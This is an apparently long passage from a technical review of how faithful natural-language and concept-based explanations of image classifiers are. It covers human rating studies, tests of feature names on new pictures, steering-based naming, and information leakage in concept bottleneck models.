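Human raters can notice a nonsensical explanation that METEOR would miss. Wojciechowski and colleagues recruited ten raters to evaluate their pipeline, five non-experts and five people who had published on explainable AI. Each rated 30 picture-explanation pairs on a scale from 1 to 5. The study compared the pipeline with an older captioning system and with NLX-GPT, a 2022 system that answers questions about pictures and explains its answers.

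| Average rating | Pipeline | NLX-GPT | Captioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 3.71 | 3.65 | 4.32 |
| Convincing | 3.07 | 2.25 | 2.08 |
| Rater understands how the model decided | 3.17 | 2.21 | 1.94 |
| Overall quality | 3.00 | 2.21 | 2.03 |

A footnote in the paper warns that the third row measures only the rater's subjective opinion, although it looks like a measure of faithfulness. The raters never saw which neurons had been active, so they could not check whether the texts were faithful. Every text from the pipeline describes what the model "detected", and this wording alone may give readers a sense of insight. A useful control would have been the same kind of text written from ten randomly chosen neurons. If raters had liked that equally well, their ratings would have had nothing to do with the classifier's reasons.

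The pipeline was also compared with two weak alternatives. For a picture that the classifier labelled "cradle", NLX-GPT explained why the picture showed a bathroom, and the captioner described a guitar case. Neither text was about the label, so a rater would be unlikely to find either convincing. GPT-4 was told to leave out features that did not suit the label, which probably raised the pipeline's ratings as well. The study is decent evidence that people prefer the pipeline's texts to those of the two alternatives, though the average overall rating of 3.00 is only the middle of the scale.

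### Explanations of wrong predictions

Readers might still sense a problem when an explanation accompanies a wrong label. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 85 doctors and medical students. Each participant judged whether a finding suggested by an AI system, such as pneumonia, was present in each of 80 chest X-rays. The suggestions were right 70% of the time. Depending on the round, participants saw no explanation, a heat map of important regions, a written explanation, or both. The text generator was trained on radiology reports and, much like the 2016 bird system, received the image's features and the predicted finding.

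Participants preferred the written explanations and thought the system with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both were equally accurate by design. But when the suggestion was wrong, they did worse with text alone than with heat maps (by 6.2 percentage points) or with both (by 7.3). The worst case was a wrong suggestion with a text that contained mostly correct medical information. People were then about 10% more likely to agree with the system than if they had seen no explanation. Across all suggestions, the four conditions did not differ significantly.

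Three radiologists judged the correctness of the explanations in this study by their medical accuracy. Kayser and colleagues point out that this is different from faithfulness. The result still matters for anyone who wants to use ratings as evidence, because a true and well-written sentence about the picture made the wrong label more convincing, even to participants with enough medical training to read the X-rays themselves.

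Heat maps do not always help people either. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) found that people guessed ages from photographs more accurately when they saw a model's predictions. Adding a heat map made no significant difference to accuracy or to trust in the model, even when the map was random and unrelated to the photograph. If people cannot tell a random explanation from a real one, their trust is not evidence of whether an explanation is faithful.

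### Predicting the classifier's answer

Asking readers to predict the classifier's output on new pictures is a better test than asking them to rate the explanations, because predictions can be checked against the actual output. If the explanations reveal how the classifier works, people who have studied some of them should be able to predict correctly.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind with 1,150 online participants, who trained on five examples and then predicted the classifier's output for seven new pictures. Uninformative explanations made their predictions less accurate than those of people who had seen no explanations. One task used pictures of huskies and wolves to bias the classifier. Biased classifiers make the test much more informative, because anyone can guess without an explanation that a classifier will label an ordinary goldfinch "goldfinch".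 If the classifier has learned to rely on thistles, only someone who has understood this will predict that it mislabels a sparrow on a thistle.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled how correct the explanations were. They used artificial charts of values over time instead of pictures, where people can rely on common sense. A simulated AI sorted the charts into two classes by a known pattern, and a highlighted region was meant to show where the pattern was. The 200 participants were split into groups, whose highlights overlapped with the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice charts with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer on 20 more.

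People did worse with 70% and 55% correct highlights than with fully correct ones, but no worse with 55% than with 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct highlights, only some participants predicted well above chance, so poor predictions don't prove that an explanation was unfaithful. Good predictions don't prove that people understood the AI's reasons either, because some participants predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

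In the same study, participants' ratings of the explanations and of their own understanding correlated with how well they predicted the AI only when the explanations were fully correct. So researchers have to establish by other means that explanations are faithful before they can trust ratings as a sign of understanding, even though the ratings were supposed to help establish faithfulness. This part of the analysis was exploratory and concerned highlighted charts, so it may not apply to sentences about pictures. It fits earlier work cited by Kayser and colleagues, in which people's preferences among explanations did not correlate with their ability to predict the model.

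### Asking a vision-language model for the reasons

The easiest way to get a "because" sentence today is to give a picture and its label to a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images, and ask it to justify the label. For a goldfinch, the justification would probably mention yellow plumage, black wings and a conical beak. But the model's only inputs are the picture and the label. If someone retrained the classifier to rely on the thistle and the label stayed the same, those inputs would not change, so the model would have no basis for a different justification. A more capable model would describe the bird better, but it would still have no information about how the classifier chose the label.

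*CAuSE* (2025) tries to solve this by starting the text generator from an internal state of the classifier. Vision-language models that were only prompted or fine-tuned did significantly worse on all of the paper's metrics. The internal state gives the generator access to the relevant information, but the generator may still write mostly from what it has learned about the label, as InterpNET could. Contrary to the paper's argument, then, using the internal state does not ensure that the text reflects the decision process.

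When a vision-language model makes the prediction itself, its explanation could in principle draw on the real reasons for that prediction. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) first asks the model for an answer alone, then shows it that answer and asks for the reasoning behind it. The paper says this separation ensures that the rationale reflects the model's own line of thought, but it is unclear why it would, since a model that had guessed could still produce a good argument for its guess in the second step.

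Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) tested such rationales in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*. Their procedure extracts the visual concepts that a model cites, edits those concepts in the picture with an image generator, and asks the question again. A language model then helps score whether the answers and explanations changed consistently. On 120 selected questions, they found what they call substantial faithfulness gaps in several vision-language models, as some of the cited concepts failed the test. The sample is small, and the score depends on both the image generator and the language model. Still, unlike a rating, the procedure can detect an explanation that is convincing but false.

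*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) proposes three checks for rationales about whether a picture is persuasive: whether the rationale is consistent with the decision, whether it is grounded in the image, and how sensitive the decision is to the rationale. Only the sensitivity check tests whether a rationale is connected to the reasons for the decision. The 2018 bird sentences could pass the other two without any connection to the classifier's reasons.

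### What readers are needed for

Readers are still needed to judge explanations, because a faithful explanation can be useless to them. "Filter 2 has a high activation" may be faithful, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to trust a label. *Help Me Help the AI* (2022) reports interviews with users of a bird identification app. Some users who saw a list of bird parts with numerical weights did not know what the weights meant, and some found the numbers overwhelming. They asked for birders' terms, such as "rump" and "wingbars". A sentence with "+3.0" after "yellow plumage" would probably draw similar complaints, so it may be better to show users each feature's share of the evidence and keep the raw contributions for developers.

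Only readers can reveal problems like these, or show that a list is too long to follow. Their ratings are most useful for comparing different wordings of the same content. If two sentences list the same features with the same contributions, it makes sense to choose the one readers understand better. But when the features differ, readers may prefer one sentence only because it resembles a field guide entry.

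## Evidence on whether features are named correctly

Naming a feature "black wings" implies that, in any picture, it responds to black wings where they appear and mostly stays inactive elsewhere. Researchers can therefore test the name on pictures not used in the explanation, whether or not the feature affected the label.

### Where the names come from

An early naming method, Network Dissection, needs pictures in which people have outlined and labelled objects and their parts. It compares the area where a neuron responds strongly with the area that people outlined for each label:

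overlap = area in both / area in either.

Suppose a neuron responds to 50 patches of the goldfinch photograph, the wings cover 40 patches, and 30 patches are in both areas. Together the two areas cover 60 patches, so the overlap with "wing" is 30/60, or 0.5. Real scores are usually far lower. Ramaswamy and colleagues, who applied the method to a scene classifier, cite a cut-off of 0.04, and most of the names in their examples scored below 0.2.

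Other methods don't need outlines. MILAN, which named the neurons in the 2024 pipeline, is a captioning network trained on detailed annotations of images. Newer systems use a general vision-language model to describe what a feature's most activating pictures have in common. CLIP-Dissect runs a set of pictures through the classifier and uses CLIP to score how well each word on a list fits each picture. It then picks the word whose scores across the pictures best match the neuron's activations.

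### Testing names on new pictures

Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, combined another naming method, concept induction, with a test of the resulting names. They trained a classifier to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as bathrooms and streets, and studied a layer of 64 neurons near its end. For each neuron, the procedure was as follows:

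1. Collect the pictures that activate the neuron to at least 80% of its maximum (positive examples) and those that activate it to at most 20% (negative examples).
2. Link the objects that people had listed for these pictures to a hierarchy of about two million categories from Wikipedia. A reasoning program then looks for a category, or a pair of categories, that fits the positive examples and not the negative ones.
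3. Search Google Images for that name and run up to about 200 of the results through the classifier.
4. Call the name confirmed if at least 80% of the pictures in a first batch activate the neuron. Use the remaining pictures for a statistical test.

The statistical test compares the ranks of a neuron's activations on pictures of the named thing with those on pictures found for other names. Dalal and colleagues rejected the null hypothesis that the two groups do not differ for 19 of the 20 confirmed names, at p < 0.05. The exception was "building", where 81% of the building pictures activated the neuron, but so did 73% of the others. By contrast, the neuron named "crosswalk" was active on 43 of 47 crosswalk pictures (91%) and on 29% of the others.

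The rate of 19 out of 20 covers only names that had already passed the 80% screen. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods for Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) lists names for all 50 neurons that at least one picture activated, so 38% of the names passed both steps. The rejected names had looked just as good before the screen, when every name scored at least 0.96. The reasoning program bases this score on the share of positive and negative examples that the name sorts correctly. "Paper towels, jar" scored 0.999, yet none of the 87 new pictures for it activated the neuron. Negative examples far outnumber positive ones, so a name can score well just by not fitting the negative examples.

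The threshold for "activating" a neuron also seems to be lower than described. According to Dalal and colleagues, a picture counts if it reaches 80% of the neuron's maximum activation, a threshold of 8.72 for the crosswalk neuron. But if 91% of the crosswalk pictures had reached 8.72, their average activation would be at least 7.98, and the reported average is 4.17. The percentages are consistent with counting every activation above zero, because in the results table the median activation on other pictures is zero for exactly those neurons that fewer than half of the other pictures activate.

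The 2024 study applied the same test to names from CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4. CLIP-Dissect chose names from 20,000 common English words. GPT-4 generated names from lists of the objects in the positive and negative examples.

| Naming method | Neurons with a name | Confirmed on new pictures | Also passed the statistical test | Different names among those confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 50 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
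| CLIP-Dissect | 48 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 50 | 27 | 25 | 14 |

Concept induction produced the most varied names, and Dalal and colleagues conclude that it is the best of the three, but GPT-4 had more neurons confirmed. Many of GPT-4's names, such as "Bathroom", "Living Room" and "Street Scene", nearly repeat the classifier's labels, so sentences built from them would be circular even if the names are accurate.

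For 31 of CLIP-Dissect's 48 names, pictures of the named thing activated the neuron less often than other pictures did. This should happen for only about half of names chosen at random. CLIP-Dissect named one neuron "bedroom", but only 9% of bedroom pictures activated it, compared with 60% of other pictures. Concept induction named the same neuron "road", and every road picture activated it. Results this bad may come from how the study ran CLIP-Dissect, so the comparison is weak evidence against the method itself.

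### Precision and recall of a name

A name can pass this test even if the feature is also active on many other things. A neuron named "central reservation", the strip that divides a main road, was active on 97.5% of pictures of central reservations and on 85% of all other pictures. The difference was still highly significant (p < 0.00001), because the test only shows that activations are higher for the named thing, not that they are low for everything else.

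Precision and recall separate these two requirements. Treating the feature as a detector of the thing it is named after,

recall = share of the pictures showing the thing that activate the feature

precision = share of the pictures activating the feature that show the thing.

The 80% screen measures only recall, but precision matters more for a "because" sentence. The software prints "it has black wings" when the feature is active, so the sentence is false if the bird's wings are not black. Low recall means that the feature misses some black wings, which does not make any printed sentence false.

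Precision also depends on how common the named thing is. If a share *p* of the pictures show it, and the feature is active on a share *t* of those and a share *n* of the rest, then

precision = *p* × *t* / [*p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *n*].

For the crosswalk neuron, *t* is 0.91 and *n* is 0.29. Its precision is 76% if half of all pictures show crosswalks, but only 3% if one in a hundred does. The central reservation neuron's precision is only 53% even when half of the pictures show a central reservation, which is hardly better than guessing.

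These figures probably understate how precise the feature names would be in a real explanation. Some of the "other" pictures show streets and may well contain a crosswalk. The crosswalk neuron also responded much more strongly to crosswalk pictures (4.17 on average, against 0.67 for the others), and a sentence built from top-ranked features tends to use strong activations. A useful test would therefore measure precision among pictures that activate the feature about as strongly as the picture being explained.

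### Why the most activating pictures mislead

Most naming tools use the pictures that activate a feature most, but those pictures usually have several things in common. If the strongest activations for a thistle feature all come from photographs of goldfinches on thistles, one can't tell from the pictures alone whether the feature responds to the plant or the bird, and a captioning model's output will probably include the bird.

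Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, found real cases of this. With the usual method, a vision-language model saw one feature's top pictures and described it as a "bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". Their alternative method, which does not use those pictures, described dense, thin branches with dark berries. They then examined 300 features for which the alternative fitted the active regions much better than the usual method. In one of their two models, the usual method named an animal for 125 of the 300 when a heat map marked the active region, but for only 19 when everything outside that region was hidden. They chose these features because the usual method had done badly on them, so the rate among all features is probably much lower.

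The strongest activations are also only a small part of a feature's range. *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature for weakly stained tissue on microscope slides. Empty slides may activate it most, since nothing on them is stained, but they are poor examples of weakly stained tissue. The paper compares names based on different parts of the range by their F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall. On tissue slides, names based on the most extreme pictures had an average F1 of 63.6%, compared with 69.9% for names based on a random choice from the top 60% of each feature's active pictures. On satellite images, the scores were 65.0% for the extremes and 71.2% for the top half. On computer-generated faces, where such outliers are rare, pictures near the top of the range gave better names.

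Contrasting pictures can help separate things that occur together. Meissen and colleagues trained an image generator to produce pairs of pictures that were meant to differ only in the feature to be named. Compared with randomly chosen contrasting pictures, these pairs raised F1 from 65.9% to 67.2% on the faces but lowered it from 68.4% to 60.5% on the tissue slides. It is easy to imagine the same face with and without glasses, but for a feature that responds to open water, the generator would have to replace most of a satellite image, and it isn't clear what should take the water's place.

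The place where a feature is most active can be misleading about what the feature represents. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, one feature has its highest activation on a bare patch of floor. The researchers traced that activation back through the network to the picture, found that it came mainly from spilled pills elsewhere in the scene, and named the feature "Despair". A method based on overlap would have compared the active area with the outline of the floor. In a late layer of the CLIP model they studied, the researchers identified this kind of mismatch by eye in 14 of the first 100 features. "Despair" is a bold interpretation of pills and a frowning face, and it would also need a test on new pictures.

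### Different pictures, different names

A naming method can only name a feature after things that appear in its pictures. Ramaswamy and colleagues used Network Dissection to name 123 neurons of one scene classifier twice, with a different collection of labelled photographs each time. The two names were very different for 60 of the neurons. For example, neuron 239 was named "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with the other.

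The researchers report that a name from one collection usually scored below the 0.04 cut-off in the other, which suggests that the two names are not usually each half right, as they would be if a neuron responded to both pool tables and horses. They suspect that the results differ because the collections do. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the photographs in one and 0.5% in the other. They advise naming features with pictures similar to those the classifier was trained on. Names from a collection of street scenes would therefore be of little use for a bird classifier, even if every scene were labelled correctly.

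The same study gives reason to doubt the names given to features. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple detectors to recognise each named concept from a network's features. On a scale adjusted for how common each item is, the median score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes that such concepts are supposed to explain. In one example, all five concepts used to explain "bathroom", including "toilet" and "screen door", were harder to detect than bathrooms. A single feature named "screen door" is unlikely to recognise screen doors better than a detector that can use all the features.

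### A name from class lists alone

A language model can give a feature a convincing name without seeing any images. In *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained bird classifiers whose final features are either 0 or 1. To name a feature, they gave a language model one list of species whose photographs turn the feature on and another of species whose photographs leave it off, then asked what distinguishes the two groups. For feature 135, the model answered "Ecomorphological Niche", separating birds that forage in woodland from birds of water and air.

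Park and colleagues consider this highly consistent with 20 sample photographs, and the two groups may well differ in this way. But the language model can draw on many facts about birds and would probably find a theme in almost any division of 200 species. Shuffling the lists would show whether the names for random divisions sound just as convincing. The name also describes where species live rather than something visible in a photograph. Seabirds are often photographed against water, so feature 135 might simply respond to water. New photographs of gulls on grass and songbirds beside ponds would help show whether it responds to the birds or the water.

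The problem is more obvious with feature 153, which the language model named "Foraging mechanics" and is supposed to separate birds that extract their food from birds that snatch it. Few photographs show a bird doing either. Park and colleagues nevertheless use these names to explain an error. For a misclassified photograph of a Bewick's wren, a small brown songbird, four of the five most important features had unusual values. The researchers conclude that the bird appeared to have a stout bill and yellow plumage and to be in open grassland. The classifier did produce the unusual values, but this description of the bird depends on untested names.

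### Switching a feature on

Ferrando and colleagues tried to avoid the problem of misleading pictures by activating the feature themselves. Vision-language models contain an image encoder, which turns a picture into activations, and a language model trained to read them. The researchers give the encoder a plain white picture. At one layer, they then change the activations *h* at every position to

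*h* + α × *d*(*k*),

where *d*(*k*) is the direction that a sparse autoencoder has learned for unit *k*, and α sets the strength. Finally, they ask the language model to describe what the image highlights. This technique, known as steering, requires no collection of pictures, so the name can't come from a bird that happened to sit on the branch.

An image generator draws pictures from each name, and the name's score is the probability that such a picture activates the feature more than a random photograph does. A score of 0.5 is chance. The table gives results for features from a middle layer of each of two models, with heat maps marking the active regions in the top pictures.

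| Basis for the name | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering on a white picture | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Five most activating pictures | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| Steering applied to those five pictures | 0.838 | 0.833 |

Steering alone produced worse names than the usual method, but combining the two produced the best names. Names based on pictures were more reliable when they resembled the names from steering, so disagreement between them can be a sign that the picture-based name is unreliable.

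The supplement to *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* reports two controls. Adding random directions instead of real features lowered the score from 0.69 to 0.44, so the names do depend on the feature. The second control gave Gemma 3 a white picture without any steering. The two smaller versions correctly described a blank space, but the largest described a stylised bird in flight. This mistake is more worrying because the largest version otherwise gave the best names, and it shows that a name can be fluent and specific even when no feature was added.

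The score does not detect the error that steering was supposed to fix. Suppose a feature responds to branches but is named "bird perched on a branch". Pictures drawn from that name will activate the feature because they contain branches, so the wrong name would pass. Pictures of birds without branches would reveal the error, but random photographs are a poor substitute for them.

Steering is also hard to apply to an ordinary classifier, which has no language model trained to take its activations as input. And steering shows how a feature affects the language model's output, whereas "it has black wings" is a claim about what in the picture activated the feature. A feature that responds to any dark patch with a hard edge might still make a language model describe a wing.

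### How well current names score

Meissen and colleagues test names more directly. They give GPT-4.1 a name and up to 200 new pictures, half of which activate the feature, and ask it which pictures fit the name. This test uses the name to predict the feature, which swaps precision and recall relative to the definitions above but leaves F1 unchanged. With the best settings, the average F1 was about 67% for faces, 70% for tissue slides and 71% for satellite images.

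Random guessing would give an F1 of 50%, but a name so vague that it fits every picture would get 67%, since its precision would be 50% and its recall 100%. A good F1 alone therefore doesn't show that a name is informative. The precision figures are more reassuring, because the feature was active on about 70 to 73% of the pictures that GPT-4.1 judged to fit the name, compared with 50% for the vague name. However, the feature was inactive on more than a quarter of the pictures judged to fit. GPT-4.1 also wrote most of the names it judged, so the scores may miss errors that come from how it interprets pictures.

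Part of the shortfall probably comes from the features rather than the naming. In a separate experiment, the team trained detectors for known attributes of faces and tested both the generated names and the true ones. The true names had an F1 of 88.2%, and the generated names had 85.2% or 87.5%, depending on the contrasting pictures. The tools therefore work well when a feature matches something people have a word for. Many sparse autoencoder features may not, in which case better naming tools would help only a little. A sentence that uses the name of such a feature should at least give the name's measured precision.

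## Evidence from how the model is built

A feature can be named correctly without having affected the label. As evidence that a feature did affect the label, many papers point to the model's design instead of running an experiment. In a concept bottleneck model, for example, the last layer receives only the concept scores, so a list of those scores and their weights describes how that layer calculates the label.

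### The argument at its strongest

*Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025) turns an existing classifier into a bottleneck model with a linear last layer. Each logit is a sum of contributions, as in the goldfinch table, but with a constant added for the class.

If "yellow plumage" contributes 3.0 to the goldfinch logit, setting its score to zero lowers the logit by exactly 3.0, whatever the other scores are. The classifier computes the logit from the products listed in the explanation, so no experiment is needed to show that they contributed to it. By contrast, explanations of deeper layers depend on a baseline or a rule for distributing relevance, and a text generator may describe things the classifier never used.

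This argument establishes two of the four claims in a "because" sentence, that the features were active and that they counted towards the class. It doesn't show that their names are right, since the arithmetic would be the same if someone swapped the names "yellow plumage" and "thistle". It also doesn't show that a shortened list is complete. For a photograph of a crate, the three concepts that Benou and Riklin Raviv list contribute 3.30, and all the others together contribute 6.22.

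The argument also requires the last layer to use the same scores that the reader sees. Concept embedding models, or CEMs, are a popular variant that breaks this rule. For each concept, a CEM computes a score *s* and two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and the last layer receives the mixture

*s* × (present vector) + (1 − *s*) × (absent vector).

The explanation shows only *s*, but the vectors can carry much more information. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier (a probe) to predict bird species from a CEM's scores alone. The probe got 69.7% right, compared with 76.9% for the CEM. When the concept labels described individual photographs instead of whole species, the gap grew to 15 percentage points. A list of a CEM's concept scores therefore doesn't fully describe how it reached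 its decision.

### Telling odd from even without the right concepts

An ordinary bottleneck model has no such side channel, but its scores can still carry information that their names don't cover. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated this leakage with handwritten digits:

1. They removed every 4 and every 5 from the data and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits.
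2. They trained one network to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", from 0 to 1.
3. They froze that network and trained a second one to tell odd from even using only the two scores.

The true value of both concepts is "no" for every picture, so the second network should have been right no more than half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

Nothing in the first network's training rewarded it for separating odd from even digits, because that training ended before the second task began. The information still leaked, because a score depends on how far a picture lies from the network's boundary between "4" and "not 4". A 9 might score 0.04 for "is a 4" and a 0 might score 0.001. Both scores mean "no", but the second network can use the difference. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the "is a 4" and "is a 5" scores both tracked the direction in which the digit pictures vary most,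 and that position along this direction is enough to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy. With a linear last layer, the contributions of these two scores would be exact, but an explanation that gave "is a 4" and "is a 5" as reasons would still make no sense.

In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) compared these soft scores with hard concepts, which are rounded to yes or no. They ran a close variant of the experiment that appears to use the digits 3 and 4.

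| Input to the odd-or-even classifier | Both digits removed | All digits present |
|---|---|---|
| Soft scores | 67.3% | 64.2% |
| Hard concepts | 50.5% | 59.6% |
| Expected from the true concepts | 50% | 60% |

The figure is 60% because two of the ten digits determine the answer, and the other eight leave a 50% chance of guessing it correctly. Hard concepts match the expected accuracy in both columns, while soft scores exceed it.

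Rounding also discards uncertainty, which can be legitimate evidence about the class. Lockhart and colleagues therefore ran the concept network many times with random neurons switched off, rounded each output, and averaged the rounded outputs. This kept accuracy at 50.2% when both digits were missing. On an artificial dataset where uncertainty about the concept helps identify the class, it raised accuracy from 51.9% to 95.2%.

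Hard concepts only partly solve this problem, because many yes-or-no answers together can describe a picture in detail. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, 100 meaningless hard concepts predicted whether a number was odd or even with 78% accuracy, compared with 92% for the soft versions of the same concepts.

### Missing concepts and the linear layer

Leakage tends to be worse when the list lacks a concept that the task requires. Mahinpei and colleagues built an artificial task with three independent yes-or-no facts, where the label is positive if at least two are true. They gave the model concepts for only two of the facts. Those two agree half the time, which settles the label. When they disagree, the label depends on the third fact, so predictions from the two true concepts alone can be only 75% accurate. A bottleneck model trained on the concepts and the label together exceeded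 90%, because its two concept scores also carried information about the third fact.

The same could happen with the goldfinch. If the concept list doesn't include "thistle", training can raise the "black wings" score whenever a thistle is in the image. The contribution of 1.8 would still be exact, but part of it would come from the thistle.

A linear last layer can cause leakage too. For example, a mark on the wing might identify a species only in combination with a certain beak. A linear layer can't express that rule even with perfect concepts, so training favours concept scores that already contain the combination. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) found more leakage in seven of nine comparisons when the task was non-linear and the last layer was linear. A linear layer therefore makes each concept's contribution easy to read,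 but it can also make the concept names less accurate.

### Measuring what leaks

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage as information. For a true concept *c*, its predicted score *ĉ* and the label *y*, their concepts-task leakage is

CTL = max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*; *y*) − *I*(*c*; *y*)] / *H*(*y*)),

averaged over the concepts. *H*(*y*) is the uncertainty about the label, and *I* is how much of that uncertainty the concept removes. In the digit experiment, *H*(*y*) is one bit and the true concepts remove none of it. An accuracy of 69% requires at least 0.11 bits, so the two scores together carry at least 11% of the information needed to tell odd from even. A companion measure compares how much pairs of concepts reveal about each other.

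These measures can detect differences between models that are equally accurate. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on artificial pictures of shapes, and both predicted the concepts and the labels almost perfectly. They then replaced the predicted scores with the true concept values. One model did as well as a last layer trained on true values, and the other did 67 percentage points worse. The second model's last layer had learned to rely on something other than the concepts, and its leakage scores were higher. The correlation between CTL and this kind of drop in performance was 0.72 across models trained on bird photographs and 0.49 on skin lesions.

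In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) instead estimate how much information about the label all the predicted scores together add to the true concepts. They train one classifier on the true concepts and another on both the true concepts and the scores, then compare the uncertainty left in their predictions of the label. The estimate mostly behaved as expected on artificial data, although it sometimes fell below zero, which is impossible for a true amount of information.

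A low leakage score does not guarantee a faithful explanation. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a leakage score (CTL) of 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck model, 0.098 for a CEM and 0.002 for an energy-based model, each from a single training run. The energy-based model has the lowest score because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so its concept scores do not explain the decision.

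The measures can also miss leakage when every picture of a class has the same concept labels, as in the standard version of the CUB bird dataset. A network could recognise the species and then predict the concepts associated with it. If those predictions were hard and always matched the labels, CTL would be zero, even if the network had not used the parts of the image that the concepts describe. Makonnen and colleagues' measure could not exceed zero for any model on these labels, because the true concepts already determine the species.

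This is a practical problem because, according to Saralajew and colleagues, the standard labels match what annotators saw in the individual photographs only about 82% of the time. But a bottleneck model in their study matched the standard labels 94.8% of the time. They conclude that accuracy this far above 82% must come from cues to the species, not from visible concepts.

### What it costs to limit leakage

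To estimate how accurately birds can be identified from the concepts alone, Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the annotators' yes-or-no answers for each photograph. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds, compared with 72.6% for an ordinary bottleneck model. Because the annotations contain mistakes, 37.5% is a rough reference, not an upper limit.

The researchers then limited how much of the image each concept score could depend on. They trained these models only on the standard concept labels and used a probe to measure how well the scores predicted the species.

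| Area available to each score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the picture | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| Patch of 33 by 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| Patch of 17 by 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| Patch of 9 by 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Restricting the scores to the largest patches lowered species accuracy by 29 percentage points, bringing it close to the reference. The smaller areas required a different network, and patches can miss real evidence about shape or pattern, so leakage does not explain all of that loss. Training the 33-pixel model to also predict species raised species accuracy to 55% but lowered concept accuracy to 70.6%.

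Other remedies are easier to apply but less thorough. Giving the concepts more weight in training usually reduces leakage, but Parisini and colleagues found that leakage never fell to zero and that too much weight made the models worse at the task.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that some leakage can be useful when the concept list is incomplete, and Saralajew and colleagues agree. That is reasonable if the goal is an accurate model that people can correct. But the explanation "because it has black wings" is misleading if the "black wings" score reflects a thistle in the image, even if the thistle helped the model classify the image.

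### Tying each concept to a region

To make concepts easier to check, Benou and Riklin Raviv give each one a map of how well it fits each part of the picture. They draw a red circle at each of 49 positions in a training picture and use CLIP to score how well every concept fits the circled area. A new layer learns to predict these maps from the classifier's features, and the last layer uses each map's pooled value. The model reached 75.3% accuracy on ImageNet, slightly better than the original network with a similarly sparse last layer (74.4%).

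The maps show where a concept scored highly, but they don't prove that the evidence came from there. CLIP still processes the picture outside the red circle, and a late feature in the underlying network can also draw on most or all of the picture. A high score for "black wings" at the wing could therefore come partly from the head or the background.

The patch-based models of Saralajew and colleagues do not have this problem, because each score comes from a single patch that anyone can look up. The researchers checked whether the highest-scoring 33-pixel patch was near the body part in the concept's name. With the standard species labels, the patch was near the right part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The model often scored the body, wings and tail from patches on the head, which is a good clue to the species. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were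 59% for the head and 46% for the body, but still only 8% for the tail. Restricting concepts to small regions makes it easier to find where a model uses the wrong evidence, but preventing this requires better labels.

### Sparse autoencoders and the unnamed remainder

A similar argument applies to a sparse autoencoder added after training, except that its units' contributions add up to the logit of the rebuilt classifier, not the original.

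Suppose the original goldfinch logit is 6.1 and the rebuilt features account for 5.2. No named unit accounts for the remaining 0.9, about 15% of the logit. If 0.4 of the 5.2 comes from the autoencoder's constant, the named units supply 4.8, or 79% of the original logit. A list that covers "90% of the evidence" from the units would then cover 71% of the original logit.

The effect on the choice between classes can be larger or smaller than 15%. The original warbler logit is 4.07, which gives goldfinch a lead of 2.03. If rebuilding also lowers the warbler logit by 0.9, the lead does not change. If it raises the warbler logit to 4.4, the lead shrinks to 0.8, and the units account for only 39% of the original lead. If it raises the warbler logit to 5.3, the rebuilt classifier would choose warbler, and the units would explain a label the original classifier did not give. A small average error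 in the features does not rule out such a change, because the error may lie in the direction that separates the two birds.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues avoid this problem by also using the rebuilt classifier to make the decision. Their sums are exact for features deep inside the network, but the later layers act like a different table of weights for each picture, depending on its features. Removing "yellow" could therefore change the weights of other features, so the logit might not fall by yellow's contribution, whereas it would with a linear last layer.

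### Making the argument checkable

Saralajew and colleagues recommend that builders publish more than the model's accuracy. Their suggestions, combined with the checks above, give a short list:

- **The full sum.** Account for the whole logit, including whatever the sentence omits. With an autoencoder, also give the reconstruction error for the lead over the runner-up, and report how often the original and rebuilt classifiers agree.
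- **Accuracy from the scores alone.** If a probe on the scores does much worse than the model, the decision probably uses something that the explanation doesn't show.
- **Accuracy from the true concepts.** Parisini and colleagues advise testing several kinds of classifier on these before building the model. If even flexible ones do badly, the list is incomplete. Builders should also say whether the labels describe individual pictures or whole classes.
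- **Accuracy with hard concepts.** A large drop after rounding means that the model relies on differences between scores that all mean "yes" or all mean "no".
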